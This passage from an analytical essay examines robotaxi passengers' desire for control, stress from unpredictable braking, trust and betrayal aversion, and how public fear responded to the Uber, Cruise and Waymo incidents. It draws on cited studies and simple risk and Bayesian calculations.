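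If feeling in control is enough to calm passengers, a company might be tempted to fit a button that does nothing. Clark and Wohl describe a similar device in gambling, a "stopper" button that brakes a slot machine's reels even though the result is already fixed by the time they spin. Players still feel that they caused the win. In a car, a fake "slow down" button would probably calm people on ordinary trips. But a passenger who saw a child run into the road might press it instead of shouting a warning or bracing herself. The company would also be getting her consent to the ride by deceiving her about it.

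### Control that makes the car less safe

A real control has the opposite problem, because the passenger can misuse it. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala) reports that three in four American adults want to be able to take over manually if something goes wrong. But a passenger who was reading email a second ago is poorly prepared to take the wheel when a problem seems to arise. The passenger may also be drunk, since drinking is a common reason for taking a taxi.

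People who most want control may take more risks when they have it. Using a video test, Hammond and Horswill found in *The influence of desire for control on drivers' risk-taking behaviour* that drivers with a strong general desire for control intended to drive faster and would pull out into smaller gaps in traffic. Even letting passengers choose the driving style could make the ride somewhat less safe. In Horswill and McKenna's study, people who imagined being passengers wanted to go faster than the car in the film, and those who imagined being drivers wanted to go faster still. If choosing the style makes passengers feel more like drivers, some will probably choose a faster ride than the car would have given them.

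One compromise is to let passengers make the car drive more cautiously, but never less. They could ask for a lower speed, gentler braking or an early end to the trip, and the car would decide how to do it safely. This still carries some risk, because other drivers might rear-end a robotaxi even more often if it travelled well below the speed of the traffic. A button that stopped the car immediately would reassure passengers more than the present one, but it would also leave more cars standing in dangerous places.

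Waymo's figures give some idea of what a working steering wheel would cost. Its cars have about 0.011 serious-injury crashes per million miles, compared with 0.214 for human drivers. Suppose passengers took over for 5% of the distance and drove as safely as the average human. The new rate would be

0.05 × 0.214 + 0.95 × 0.011 ≈ 0.021 crashes per million miles.

That is nearly double the present rate, but still 90% below the human one. Existing passengers would be less safe. Anyone who switched from an average human driver because of the steering wheel would avoid about 19 times as much risk per mile as each existing passenger gained. If the wheel increased ridership by more than about 5%, and all the new passengers switched from average human drivers, there would be fewer serious crashes overall.

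The result depends heavily on how well people drive when they take over. If they were ten times as dangerous as an average driver, because they were startled or had misread the situation, the rate would rise to about 0.117. Ridership would then have to more than double before the extra control prevented more serious crashes than it caused.

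## Unpredictable driving and passenger stress

Passengers who can't control a vehicle may tolerate it more easily if they can predict what it will do next. A train passenger can't operate the brakes, but she knows which station is coming and has time to put her book away. Some researchers treat this foresight as a mental substitute for control.

Unpredictable driving also matters to step 3 of the argument from the average, the claim that risk of harm should decide between two otherwise similar rides. A car can frighten its passengers or make them sick without hitting anything. If only one of two cars does this, the rides aren't otherwise similar, so step 3 gives no reason to choose between them on risk alone.

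### Four things to keep apart

Stress is how the mind and body respond to a threat or demand, for example with tension, a faster heartbeat or sweaty hands. Discomfort is anything unpleasant about the ride, from a cold cabin to nausea. Momentary perceived risk is how dangerous the ride seems at a given moment. Predictability is how well a passenger can anticipate what the car will do next.

Physical discomfort, perceived danger and stress often occur together, but they don't have to. Suppose a robotaxi passes within a hand's width of a cyclist. The passenger feels no jolt and is physically comfortable, but for a second the ride seems very dangerous. Later, the car approaches a traffic light that has just turned red. She sees the light and braces herself, and the car stops hard enough to throw her bag off the seat. The stop is unpleasant, but it doesn't surprise her, and she never feels in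 danger. Then, forty minutes before her flight closes, the car turns away from the airport without explanation. The road is empty and the ride is smooth, but she is more stressed than at any other point in the trip.

Predictable driving isn't always reassuring either. A car that follows too closely on every trip is easy to predict and still alarming.

### Why uncertainty is stressful

The clearest evidence that uncertainty itself causes stress comes from a guessing game with electric shocks. In *Computations of uncertainty mediate acute stress responses in humans* (2016), de Berker, Rutledge and colleagues had 45 people play 320 rounds each. In every round, participants saw one of two rocks on a screen and guessed whether there was a snake under it. If there was, they got a painful shock to the left hand, whatever they had guessed. A correct guess earned them five pence. The odds changed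 without warning every 26 to 38 rounds, so a rock that had a snake under it 90% of the time might then have one only half the time.

De Berker and colleagues used each person's guesses to estimate how likely that person thought a shock was in each round. If p is that probability, the uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when p is 50% and only 0.09 when p is 10% or 90%. Participants rated their stress 65 times during the game. They felt most stressed when uncertainty was highest, that is, when they thought a shock was about 50% likely. Their pupils were also wider at those times, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating, was higher. Recent shocks also raised stress.

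The effect was moderate. In the main comparison, uncertainty accounted for about 5% of the variation in pupil size and 10% of the variation in skin conductance.

De Berker and colleagues distinguished this randomness from two other kinds of uncertainty, not knowing the odds and not knowing whether the odds are about to change. They estimated a probability of about 85% that randomness was the best of the four explanations they compared for people's stress ratings. If that holds in cars, experience will calm passengers less than one might hope. After fifty rides, a passenger may know that her robotaxi sometimes brakes sharply, but she still won't know when it will, unless she has learned that it always happens at the same junction.

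The game resembles a robotaxi ride in that participants couldn't prevent the shocks, just as a passenger can't prevent the car from braking. But the shocks were frequent, and their strength was on the border between the top two levels of a five-point pain scale, whereas a sudden stop usually hurts nobody. Participants also had to make a prediction every few seconds, while a passenger can look at her phone and ignore the road.

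The formula has little bearing on the fear of a crash. When p, the chance of a crash, is one in a million, p × (1 − p) is almost the same, and making the car safer only makes a tiny number smaller. The game is a better model of small events that happen on many rides, such as braking, swerving or hesitating at a junction.

Another experiment used the threat of a drop, which is closer to the movement of a car than a shock is. In *Uncertain Drop vs. Socially Evaluated Cold Pressor* (2026), an uncertain drop produced stronger physical signs of stress than a standard cold-water test. The two tests differ in much more than uncertainty, though, so the result adds only a little to the evidence from the shocks.

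### Commuters and unpredictable journeys

Some evidence from real journeys comes from train passengers, who have no more control than people in a robotaxi. Evans, Wener and Phillips (2002), in *The Morning Rush Hour*, recruited 56 regular train commuters from New Jersey to Manhattan. On the way to work, the commuters rated how predictable and how stressful their journey was, then spent ten minutes correcting errors in a text. They gave a saliva sample as they got off and, for comparison, another at home at the same time of day on a weekend. The researchers tested the samples for the stress hormone cortisol.

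| How unpredictable commuters found the journey | Stress (1 to 5) | Rise in cortisol (µg/dl) | Errors corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2.98 | 0.26 | 56% |
| Medium | 3.15 | 0.28 | 51% |
| High | 3.22 | 0.39 | 58% |

People who found their commute less predictable reported more stress and had a larger rise in cortisol. After adjusting for income, each additional point of unpredictability on a five-point scale was associated with a 0.42-point increase in reported stress. Unpredictability accounted for about 11% of the variation in reported stress and 7% of the variation in cortisol. It was not detectably related to performance on the proofreading task.

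Evans and colleagues acknowledge that stressed people may simply judge their journeys to be less predictable. They think this is less likely to explain the cortisol result, and they found no link between unpredictability and cortisol at home. But the sample was small and consisted of well-paid volunteers, some of whom may have signed up for the 1 in 25 chance of winning a commuter pass.

The questions were also mostly about the journey as a whole, such as "I can usually predict when I get to work". The study therefore supports the idea that delays and strange routes are stressful, but not that sudden movements are.

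*Comparing stress of car and train commuters* (Wener and Evans, 2011) found that people who drove to work were more stressed and in worse moods than people who took the train. Effort and predictability largely accounted for the difference. Commuters who switched from driving to a robotaxi would avoid the effort of driving but would still face traffic. Knowing about a delay may help even if nothing can shorten it. According to York University, a team of commuting researchers recommends accurate real-time travel information as well as more reliable services. Robotaxi passengers can usually see the route and the remaining time on a screen, which many bus passengers can't.

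### How to tell whether a passenger is stressed

The simplest way to measure passengers' stress is to ask them after the ride. But people judge a past experience more by its most striking moments than by its length, and a single score can't show whether a ride was briefly terrifying or mildly worrying throughout.

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings*, tried to recover what such scores leave out. They showed 2,164 people videos of 105 motorway events involving an automated car, divided into short clips, and asked them to rate the most dangerous moment of each clip. From the 141,628 ratings, they estimated how perceived risk rose and fell during each event. They assumed that perceived risk rises quickly after a manoeuvre and declines more slowly, and took the shape of that curve from a separate simulator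 study in which people rated risk continuously.

Two of the clips had similar peak risk on a scale from 0 to 10. In the first, the car followed another closely the whole time, and the peak and average were both 5.4. In the second, a car ahead braked suddenly, and the risk peaked at 5.1 but averaged only 2.8. A passenger who rated only the worst moment of each clip would give them nearly the same score, though she would have been on edge for much more of the first.

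These curves are estimates, but they did well when He and colleagues tested the method on nine simulator events they had held back. The typical error was about 0.3 points. However, all nine events were of the same kind, in which a car merges and brakes hard.

Researchers can also ask passengers to rate their comfort during the ride. In *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025) put 32 people in a moving simulator and gave them a knob to turn between 0 (extremely uncomfortable) and 10 (extremely comfortable). The simulator reproduced recorded drives around a bend to a stop sign, in a calm or "dynamic" style, with or without a pedestrian crossing. The knob recorded changes in comfort from moment to moment, but having to report comfort continuously may change it.

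Physical measures avoid that problem because passengers don't have to answer questions, but the results are hard to interpret. Skin conductance rises when people feel unsafe, and also when they feel sick or concentrate. Pupils react to light, so De Berker and colleagues matched the brightness of their pictures, which researchers can't do for a real street.

The physical measures are also inconsistent with one another. In the shock experiment, people whose reported stress depended more on uncertainty also tended to have stronger pupil and skin reactions, but people with strong pupil reactions did not reliably have strong skin reactions. In the simulator events that He and colleagues analysed, pupils typically widened about 0.4 seconds before the estimated risk rose, while heart rate lagged about 2.5 seconds behind it. Events with a higher peak in perceived risk did not reliably produce a higher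 peak in pupil size or heart rate.

Facial expressions were the least informative measure. Van Elburg and colleagues ran facial-expression software on recordings of the most alarming drive, in which the car braked late for a pedestrian. Of the 24 people whose faces they could analyse, 15 showed no detectable reaction. Eight of the other nine looked happy at some point, and four looked surprised. Fear was never the dominant expression. The software is relatively poor at recognising fear, but the researchers also watched the videos and found no obvious reactions that it had missed. A company that monitored passengers through a cabin camera might therefore conclude that a frightened passenger was calm or even happy.

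Skin conductance was a better indicator, since it differed between the calm and dynamic styles. Yet a model that used it to predict people's comfort ratings was wrong by 1.7 points on average, compared with 1.3 for a model that used only the car's movements. Combining the two didn't reduce the error. All the participants experienced the same recorded drives, which made it easier to predict comfort from movement. Even so, a car's movements seem to predict passengers' comfort at least as well as skin conductance does, and neither can replace asking passengers how comfortable they are.

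### What makes a ride more stressful

Late, hard braking made van Elburg and colleagues' participants clearly less comfortable, and the drop in comfort was twice as large when a pedestrian was at the crossing. When the car drove calmly, the pedestrian made no significant difference to comfort. Apart from the wait while he crossed, the car moved in exactly the same way with and without him, so harder braking can't explain the difference. Participants were probably thinking about what would happen if the car didn't stop.

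Small gaps have a similar effect. In He and colleagues' motorway videos, perceived risk was higher when the car was close to other vehicles, travelling fast or needed to brake hard to avoid a collision. Signs of conflict, such as closing speed and the need to brake, carried 58% of the weight in the study's predictive model while risk was rising from a medium level, and 43% while it was steady at that level. As risk fell, distance and speed mattered more, so passengers may need to see the gap open up before they relax. However, the participants were only watching videos, so they felt no braking and were in no danger.

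Motion sickness depends on predictability too. Drivers rarely get carsick, partly because they know when the car is about to turn or brake. In a closed cabin on rails, the same back-and-forth movement made people feel about 50% sicker, by their own ratings, when its timing or direction was irregular. Robotaxi passengers can see most bends coming if they look out of the window, but not while they answer email, which is one of the attractions of not having to drive. The same is true in an ordinary taxi, so motion sickness is a reason to avoid robotaxis only if they drive less smoothly.

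Most evidence from real robotaxis comes from passengers' accounts, which can show what bothers people but not how much. For *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people who had used robotaxis in Chinese cities and took 22 rides themselves. Interviewees complained of over-cautious driving and too little information about what the car was doing. They also worried about how it would handle unusual road conditions and didn't know what to do in an emergency. On one of the researchers' rides, the car repeatedly prompted them to fasten their seat belts, then set off before one of them had done so, although other robotaxis had waited. The lapse was small, but it gives a passenger who notices it less reason to rely on the car's later messages.

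In other respects, the interviewees found robotaxis more predictable than human drivers. One woman liked the fixed pick-up points, because drivers for the ride-hailing company Didi sometimes phoned to move the meeting place. Another was confident that a robotaxi wouldn't take a detour on purpose. Several were glad to be rid of drivers who smoked, looked at their phones or argued with other motorists. Human drivers can be unpredictable too, and for some passengers that is a reason to choose a self-driving car.

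Some interviewees were anxious about having less control, while others felt safer than with a human driver because the car was cautious and obeyed the law. All 18 were aged 19 to 29 and had chosen to ride, often because it was cheap. People who refuse to ride might well react differently.

### What makes it calmer

Van Elburg and colleagues' calm drives show that driving gently helps. Comfort stayed high in those drives and generally rose after the car had stopped for the pedestrian. Some participants said that seeing it brake in good time had increased their trust. Seeing the car handle a manoeuvre well may reassure passengers more than riding on an empty road does.

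But more caution isn't always better. The interviewees in China complained about slow, hesitant driving, and van Elburg and colleagues cite another simulator study in which people didn't always prefer the more defensive style when pedestrians were crossing. Passengers may find it hard to predict a car that stops for things no human driver would.

Familiarity with a manoeuvre seems to remove some of the surprise but not the discomfort. In van Elburg and colleagues' study, each participant experienced every drive at least twice. Most of those whose faces reacted the first time reacted less, or not at all, the second time, but their comfort ratings were much the same. A regular customer would experience far more repetitions than this. Deng and He interviewed one man who had taken more than 100 robotaxi rides, and their interviewees generally valued the cars' consistency.

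A warning can make an irregular movement predictable. Kuiper, Bos and colleagues, in *Knowing what's coming*, moved 20 people back and forth on a rail track for two 15-minute sessions, with irregular pauses and changes of direction. The movements were the same in both sessions, but in only one session, sounds announced the timing and direction of each movement in advance. Those warnings reduced motion sickness. A robotaxi could use similar sounds before a planned turn or stop, but not before it brakes for a child who has just run into the road.

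The car can explain a sudden event only as it happens or afterwards. Deng and He describe a study by Gu and colleagues in which detailed written explanations helped keep passengers' sense of safety stable during incidents. They also describe a virtual-reality experiment by Brandt and colleagues in which trust rose when speech was added to the car's text messages, and rose again when a human avatar was added. Trust isn't the same as calm, and neither study settles whether a warning before braking works better than an explanation after it. A later explanation can't prevent the fright, but it may change what the passenger expects next time.

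Information can also make a ride seem worse. Before the last four drives, van Elburg and colleagues told participants that the car might now hit a pedestrian. This was untrue, and the drives were the same as before. One participant was still sure that the car had become more aggressive, and was surprised to learn that it hadn't. A screen that highlighted every possible danger might affect nervous passengers in the same way.

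### Two cars with the same crash rate

Suppose two robotaxi companies, A and B, have identical crash rates at every level of severity. A's cars drive smoothly, but B's cars brake hard on one ride in ten for no reason the passenger can see. Sudden braking makes rear-end collisions more likely, so B's cars must be avoiding some other crashes that A's cars have. Someone who takes 500 rides a year would experience this braking on about 50 of them with B and none with A.

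The crash rate can't show this difference because it doesn't count stops that cause no crash. More data wouldn't help, because the two rates would still be the same after a billion miles.

Choosing A over B is easy, and it is consistent with step 3 because their crash risks are equal. Choosing between B and an average human driver is harder. If B's cars were as safe as Waymo's, a five-mile ride with B would avoid roughly a one-in-a-million risk of a serious-injury crash but carry a one-in-ten chance of a fright. If the human driver never brakes without apparent cause, that is about 100,000 frights for every serious-injury crash avoided. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how bad the frights are, which crash statistics don't measure.

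The passenger may also take the braking as evidence that the car is unsafe, and this can be rational. Suppose she initially believes there is a 5% chance that the car has a dangerous fault, and that a sound car brakes without apparent cause on 2% of rides and a faulty one on 20%. If the car does so on her first ride, the odds that it is faulty rise tenfold, from 1:19 to 10:19, a probability of about 34%. If she has already had nine smooth rides, the probability is only about 8%. A first-time passenger therefore has much more reason to be alarmed by the same stop than a regular passenger whose earlier rides were smooth.

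Knowing B's crash record should make her less worried, because it already includes any crashes the braking fault has caused. But the record covers the whole fleet up to now, so it can't rule out a dirty sensor on this particular car or a new problem introduced by last night's software update.

Sudden braking can also be a sign of good driving, since the car may have detected a cyclist the passenger couldn't see behind a parked van. A screen that showed her the cyclist would make the stop a reason to trust the car. But if the screen showed a pedestrian where there was plainly nobody, she would have more reason to worry than if it had shown nothing. Companies therefore have an incentive to show passengers less than they could.

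### Psychological safety as an engineering requirement

Car-safety standards deal with physical harm, so company B could meet all of them and still frighten its passengers every week. In 2024, engineers at the consultancy Capgemini Engineering and researchers at two British universities proposed that developers treat such frights as hazards in their own right. Their updated method, *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles* (Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues, 2026), divides psychological safety into trust, perceived control, predictability and perceived support. Perceived support includes whether the car explains its actions and helps when something goes wrong.

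Their method adapts an existing form of hazard analysis that looks for failures of control as well as broken parts. Analysts list the psychological losses an occupant could suffer, such as fear or loss of trust, and the hazards that could cause them, such as unexpected driving. Next, they draw a diagram of what controls what. For each command, they ask what would happen if the car failed to give it, gave it when it shouldn't, gave it at the wrong time, or stopped it too early or too late. They then work out how each failure might happen, rate its importance, and refine the requirements meant to prevent it.

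Sirgabsou and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns into a narrow street at dawn. A dog pulls its owner out from between two parked cars, and both stop at the edge of the road. The car could slow down and steer around them, but it makes an emergency stop, and its occupant worries that someone will hit it from behind. The researchers identify both the abrupt braking and the lack of an explanation as problems.

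The ratings run from A to D, with D the most serious. Analysts grade how severe the psychological effect is (1 to 3), how often the situation arises (1 to 4) and how hard it is to control (1 to 3). The ratings in the published table match the sum of the three grades, with 7 giving an A, 8 a B, 9 a C and 10 a D. Lower totals need only ordinary quality management.

The rating of Company B's unexplained stops depends heavily on the analyst's judgment. If the stops get the highest grades for frequency (4) and difficulty of control (3), an analyst who thinks they surprise passengers (severity 1) would rate them B, while one who thinks they shock passengers (severity 3) would rate them D. Better measurements of stress could settle which rating is right, but the simulator studies show that current measurements are unreliable.

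The same team describes a trial of the method in *Engineering Psychological Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). Engineers from Route 25, a Portuguese project on automated driving, applied it to a module that monitors a car's speed and steering. If the car exceeds a limit, such as 40 km/h, the module switches off automated driving and alerts the safety driver. None of the engineers had assessed psychological safety before, but they completed every step and identified nine hazards and 14 ways psychological harm could occur. One of these was emergency braking without a visible cause, and the proposed remedy was for the car to explain why it had braked. The engineers strongly agreed that the method was clear and usable.

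The trial is good evidence that engineers can follow the method. Sirgabsou and colleagues leave the question of whether following it makes anyone calmer to future work. No passengers took part, and nobody measured stress. The team that devised the method also designed the feedback form, met the engineers regularly during the trial and judged the results. The module came from a Level 3 car, in which someone must be ready to take over, so many of the requirements were about warning that person in time. Those requirements don't apply to robotaxi passengers, who never have to take over.

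A requirement to avoid alarming stops could also make cars more dangerous. The easiest way to reduce unexplained braking is to require stronger evidence of an obstacle before the car brakes, but the car would then sometimes brake too late to avoid hitting a pedestrian. Requiring the car to explain its stops to passengers avoids this problem, provided that it brakes before it explains.

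## Trust and the effect of a single crash

When a robotaxi brakes for no visible reason, the passenger may read on the screen that it stopped for a cyclist. She can't go back to look for the cyclist, and she couldn't have inspected the software before she got in. If she accepts the explanation, she is trusting the car and the company behind it.

Trust is the willingness to rely on something one cannot check. *Psychological roadblocks to the adoption of self-driving vehicles* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2017) defines it similarly, as being comfortable with one's own vulnerability for some benefit. Trust differs from perceived risk. A patient can trust her surgeon completely and still think the operation is dangerous. A father may distrust the man running a fairground ride but think the ride is safe, because he has just watched an inspector test every bolt.

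Trust can affect whether people accept a risk, as it seemed to among the students in Liu, Wang and Vincent's taxi experiments. It also affects whether they believe the safety record. Hardly anyone can count a fleet's crashes and miles, and even the IIHS researchers had to rely on Waymo's own mileage figures. So a passenger who cares about risk but distrusts the company can hear the figures and still not change her mind.

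### Why one crash can outweigh millions of miles

People tend to judge a risk as higher when examples of it come to mind easily. In May 2016, a driver using Tesla's Autopilot, a driver-assistance system, died in a crash. According to Shariff and colleagues, every major news organisation covered the death, and none of the other 40,200 road deaths in the United States that year received such wide coverage. Someone who remembers only that death has a badly skewed sample of road deaths.

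A self-driving car's successes are also harder to see than its failures. A passenger notices when the car hits something, but she may never know that it avoided a collision by slowing down early. Shariff and colleagues compare this to the CIA, whose failures become public while its successes stay secret.

Paul Slovic, who developed the research on dread, argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to lose than to gain. He had asked students how invented news items about a nuclear power plant would affect their trust in its managers. Bad news generally had a larger effect than good news. But an accident and a clean inspection aren't equally informative, so the result doesn't prove that people give bad news more weight than it deserves.

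A third explanation is betrayal aversion, a strong dislike of being harmed by a person or thing trusted to provide protection. In 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff asked people to choose between two equally priced cars with different airbags. A driver in a serious crash had a 2% chance of dying with the first airbag and a 1% chance with the second, plus a 0.01% chance of being killed by the second airbag itself. More than two-thirds of participants chose the first, even though it carried nearly twice the total risk of death. Most people also preferred a less effective vaccine to one with a tiny chance of causing the harm it was meant to prevent. When the extra 0.01% risk didn't involve betrayal, most chose the option with the lower total risk, so they had apparently understood the numbers.

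To prefer the first airbag consistently, a person would have to consider a death caused by the airbag more than 100 times as bad as one it failed to prevent. If passengers judged robotaxis the same way, a 95% reduction in serious crashes would not be enough, because it makes them only 20 times rarer. This would be true only if passengers saw every serious crash as a betrayal by the car, even when another driver hit it.

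Betrayal aversion could count for or against the robotaxi, depending on how passengers think of the car. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues found in *Betrayal Aversion* that people were generally less willing to take a risk that depended on another person's trustworthiness than one with the same odds that depended on chance. Passengers who think of the car as an impersonal machine may feel more exposed to betrayal by a taxi driver, while those who think of it as a safety device, like an airbag, may feel more exposed to betrayal by the car. A company that advertises its cars as safer than human drivers probably encourages the second view.

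People also differ a great deal in how averse they are to betrayal. In *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task* (Aimone, Ball and King-Casas, 2015), 56 students stated the lowest odds of a fair return they would accept when risking money on another person, and when taking the same gamble on chance. About 45% required better odds to bet on the person, while 32% required better odds to bet on chance. On average, the students required odds only 4 percentage points better for the person. In *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022), a survey of 888 Americans, over a third were betrayal-averse, and this lowered acceptance of a vaccine by 8% to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal.

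*Safety First?*, by Koehler and Gershoff, also reports five later studies in which people chose the safer product more often when, for example, they saw the risks in visual form or were choosing for somebody else. A robotaxi company could try showing its crash figures as pictures, though none of these studies involved choosing a taxi.

### The same crash with a human or a machine driving

In *Machines versus Humans* (2019), Peng Liu, Du and Xu reported five experiments in which 1,267 people in total read about crashes involving either a self-driving car or a human-driven one. People tended to judge a crash as more severe if it involved a self-driving car, whether or not the victim died and whether or not that car had caused it. They also found crashes involving self-driving cars less acceptable. The researchers' explanation is that people already had more negative feelings about self-driving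 cars, which made them react more negatively to the crash.

Some participants may have rated the crash as more severe when a computer was driving because they took "severe" to include what the crash implied about the future. A death caused by faulty software may be the first of several, whereas a death caused by one drunk driver is weak evidence about other drivers. The ratings could therefore reflect more than bias, even though the victim is no more badly hurt.

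A 2020 study by Edmond Awad and colleagues seemed to find the opposite. Participants read about a car that had killed a pedestrian while two drivers, such as a human and a machine, shared control. When only one driver had made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both drivers had made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, warned that the public might under-react to such crashes and let manufacturers off too lightly (Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*).

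The two findings are compatible. Liu, Du and Xu asked how bad a crash was, while Awad and colleagues asked who was to blame for it, and someone can find a crash appalling and still blame mainly the human. The studies also considered different kinds of car. In a car with shared control, the human is often expected to catch the machine's mistakes, so people have a reason to blame the human for missing one. A robotaxi passenger has no such job, so Awad and colleagues' result gives robotaxi companies little reason to expect leniency.

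Later studies mostly found that people judge machines more harshly, even in cars with shared control. *People Blame a Vehicle's Automated System More Than Its Driver* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2021) describes experiments, again led by Peng Liu, in which participants blamed an automated system that caused a crash more than a human driver who caused one. This conflicts with the results of Awad and colleagues, who found no such difference when only one driver was at fault. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues at Cardiff University gave 206 people 18 descriptions of incidents, from near misses to major accidents. Participants usually blamed an autonomous system more than a human who had done the same thing.

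But people don't always hold self-driving cars to a harsher standard. *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* compared reactions to six crashes, each identical except for whether a human or a self-driving car was driving. People blamed the car more and trusted it less in five of them, but judged the human much more harshly in the sixth. A follow-up experiment traced this to how much better people thought a human driver could have foreseen the incident. People seem to judge each kind of driver by what they think it should be capable of. That can be reasonable, since a car with laser sensors can see better in the dark than a person, but only if their ideas about the technology are accurate.

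Rachlinski and Wistrich, in *Judging Autonomous Vehicles*, found a bias against self-driving cars among 967 American trial judges. A company could therefore pay more for a crash than a human driver would, even if its passengers didn't react to the crash.

### The Uber crash and ten years of fear

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to be watching the road, so the car was not self-driving in the strict sense.

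The police released video of the crash within days. Uber stopped its road tests, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test there. In May, the National Transportation Safety Board reported that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg about six seconds before the impact. To avoid erratic behaviour, Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving and relied on the employee to brake, which made the ride smoother but put pedestrians at greater risk.

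In surveys by the American Automobile Association (AAA), the share of drivers who said they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car rose from 63% in late 2017 to 73% in April 2018, according to Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018).

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride | Notable event beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% | |
| Late 2017 | 63% | |
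| April 2018 | 73% | Uber crash, March 2018 |
| Early 2019 | 71% | |
| 2022 | 55% | |
| 2023 | 68% | |
| Early 2024 | 66% | Cruise crash, October 2023 |
| Early 2025 | 61% | General Motors gives up Cruise's robotaxis |

The April survey had about 1,000 respondents, so a rise of 10 points is too large to be a sampling accident. The timing also fits, though Insurance Journal's *How Safe Must Driverless Vehicles Be to Be Accepted?* (2018) notes that a Tesla driver had died in California the same month. The respondents didn't yet know about the disabled brakes, so they were reacting to the death and early accounts of it.

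The other survey results make the crash look less important. Fear had just fallen by 15 points within a year. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reports that fear rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, and there was no comparable death in between. If opinion can move that far without a famous crash, it is hard to know how much of the 2018 rise the Uber crash caused.

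Fear of self-driving cars fell between 2017 and 2025, but trust fell too. In early 2017, 78% were afraid and 19% said they would trust the car, which left almost nobody undecided. *Americans Are Still Afraid Of Robotaxis* (Kothari, 2025) reports that in the 2025 survey, 61% were afraid, 13% trusted the car and 26% were unsure.

The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) reports that drivers became less comfortable with the idea of fully automated robotaxis over the period, but more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways. Their most common concern was a malfunction. Waymo built up most of its good safety record during these years, so the record can't have reassured the country as a whole very much.

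### What Cruise left out

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, knocked her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi and drove away. The robotaxi braked but hit her too. After stopping, it tried to pull over while she was still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise told journalists about the human driver and showed them video that ended before the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only that part too, and that the department had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the department the full video. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that Cruise's staff had tried to show regulators the whole recording, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging.

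On October 24, the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, saying that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Two days later, Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide. It then recalled 950 cars to change how they responded after a collision, and its chief executive resigned. In 2024, the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for incomplete crash reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for a false one. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

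Public fear barely changed, with AAA's next survey putting it at 66%, two points lower than the year before (CollisionWeek's *AAA Survey Says Fear of Self-Driving Cars Persists* (2024)). The survey recorded only whether people were afraid, so it may have missed an increase in fear among those who already were. Cruise's ridership fell to zero only because the service stopped, so it is impossible to tell whether passengers would have kept riding.

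### School buses and a child in Santa Monica

In September 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around a school bus that had stopped to let children off. The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported that its bus cameras had recorded Waymos illegally passing its buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. Nobody was hurt in any of these incidents, but some of those in Austin happened after Waymo said it had updated the software to deal with the problem.

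The district asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when children were getting on and off the buses, but the company refused. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October. In December, Waymo issued a software recall covering about 3,000 cars and acknowledged that it needed to do better around school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation in January 2026.

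On January 23, 2026, a Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo informed NHTSA the same day. The following week, it published an account saying that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that its own model showed an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough for a street outside a school at that hour. The question is fair because Waymo's comparison assumes that the human would have been driving at a similar speed before braking.

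None of the available surveys isolates the effect of these incidents. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) describes a survey of 1,280 residents of Los Angeles County, which includes Santa Monica, that began four weeks after the child was hit. Most were sceptical of robotaxis' safety, but there was no earlier round to show whether opinion had changed. In Texas, a June 2026 poll found support for self-driving vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies (Ardary (2026), in *Poll*). Texans may have been thinking of the school buses, or they may want strict rules for any new vehicle.

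Waymo's service continued to grow, from about 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025 to more than 400,000 in February 2026, by the company's own figures. According to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026), Americans' impression of the company worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. These trends are compatible, since someone in a newly served city may think less of Waymo than she did a year ago but now be able to order a ride.

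### When one crash should change an estimate

Shariff and colleagues warned in 2017 of "outsized reactions" to crashes that were bound to happen. Whether a reaction is outsized depends on how much the crash should have changed people's minds, which we can estimate using Bayes' rule.

Suppose a fleet is either sound, with 0.02 serious crashes per million miles, or faulty, with 0.2, which is about the human rate. Each crash makes the odds that the fleet is faulty 10 times higher, because a faulty fleet crashes 10 times as often. Each uneventful million miles lowers them slightly. After k crashes in m million miles,

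new odds = old odds × 10ᵏ × e^(−0.18m).

One crash therefore cancels out the reassurance from ln 10 / 0.18, or about 13 million uneventful miles. A person who gives one crash more weight than ten million quiet miles may be reasoning perfectly well. How much it should change her overall estimate depends on what she knew already:

| When the crash happens | Chance of a fault just before | Chance just after |
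|---|---|---|
| After a new company's first million miles | 8% | 48% |
| After 100 million miles with two earlier crashes | 1 in 5.9 million | 1 in 590,000 |
| 4 million miles after a software update | 0.5% | 5% |

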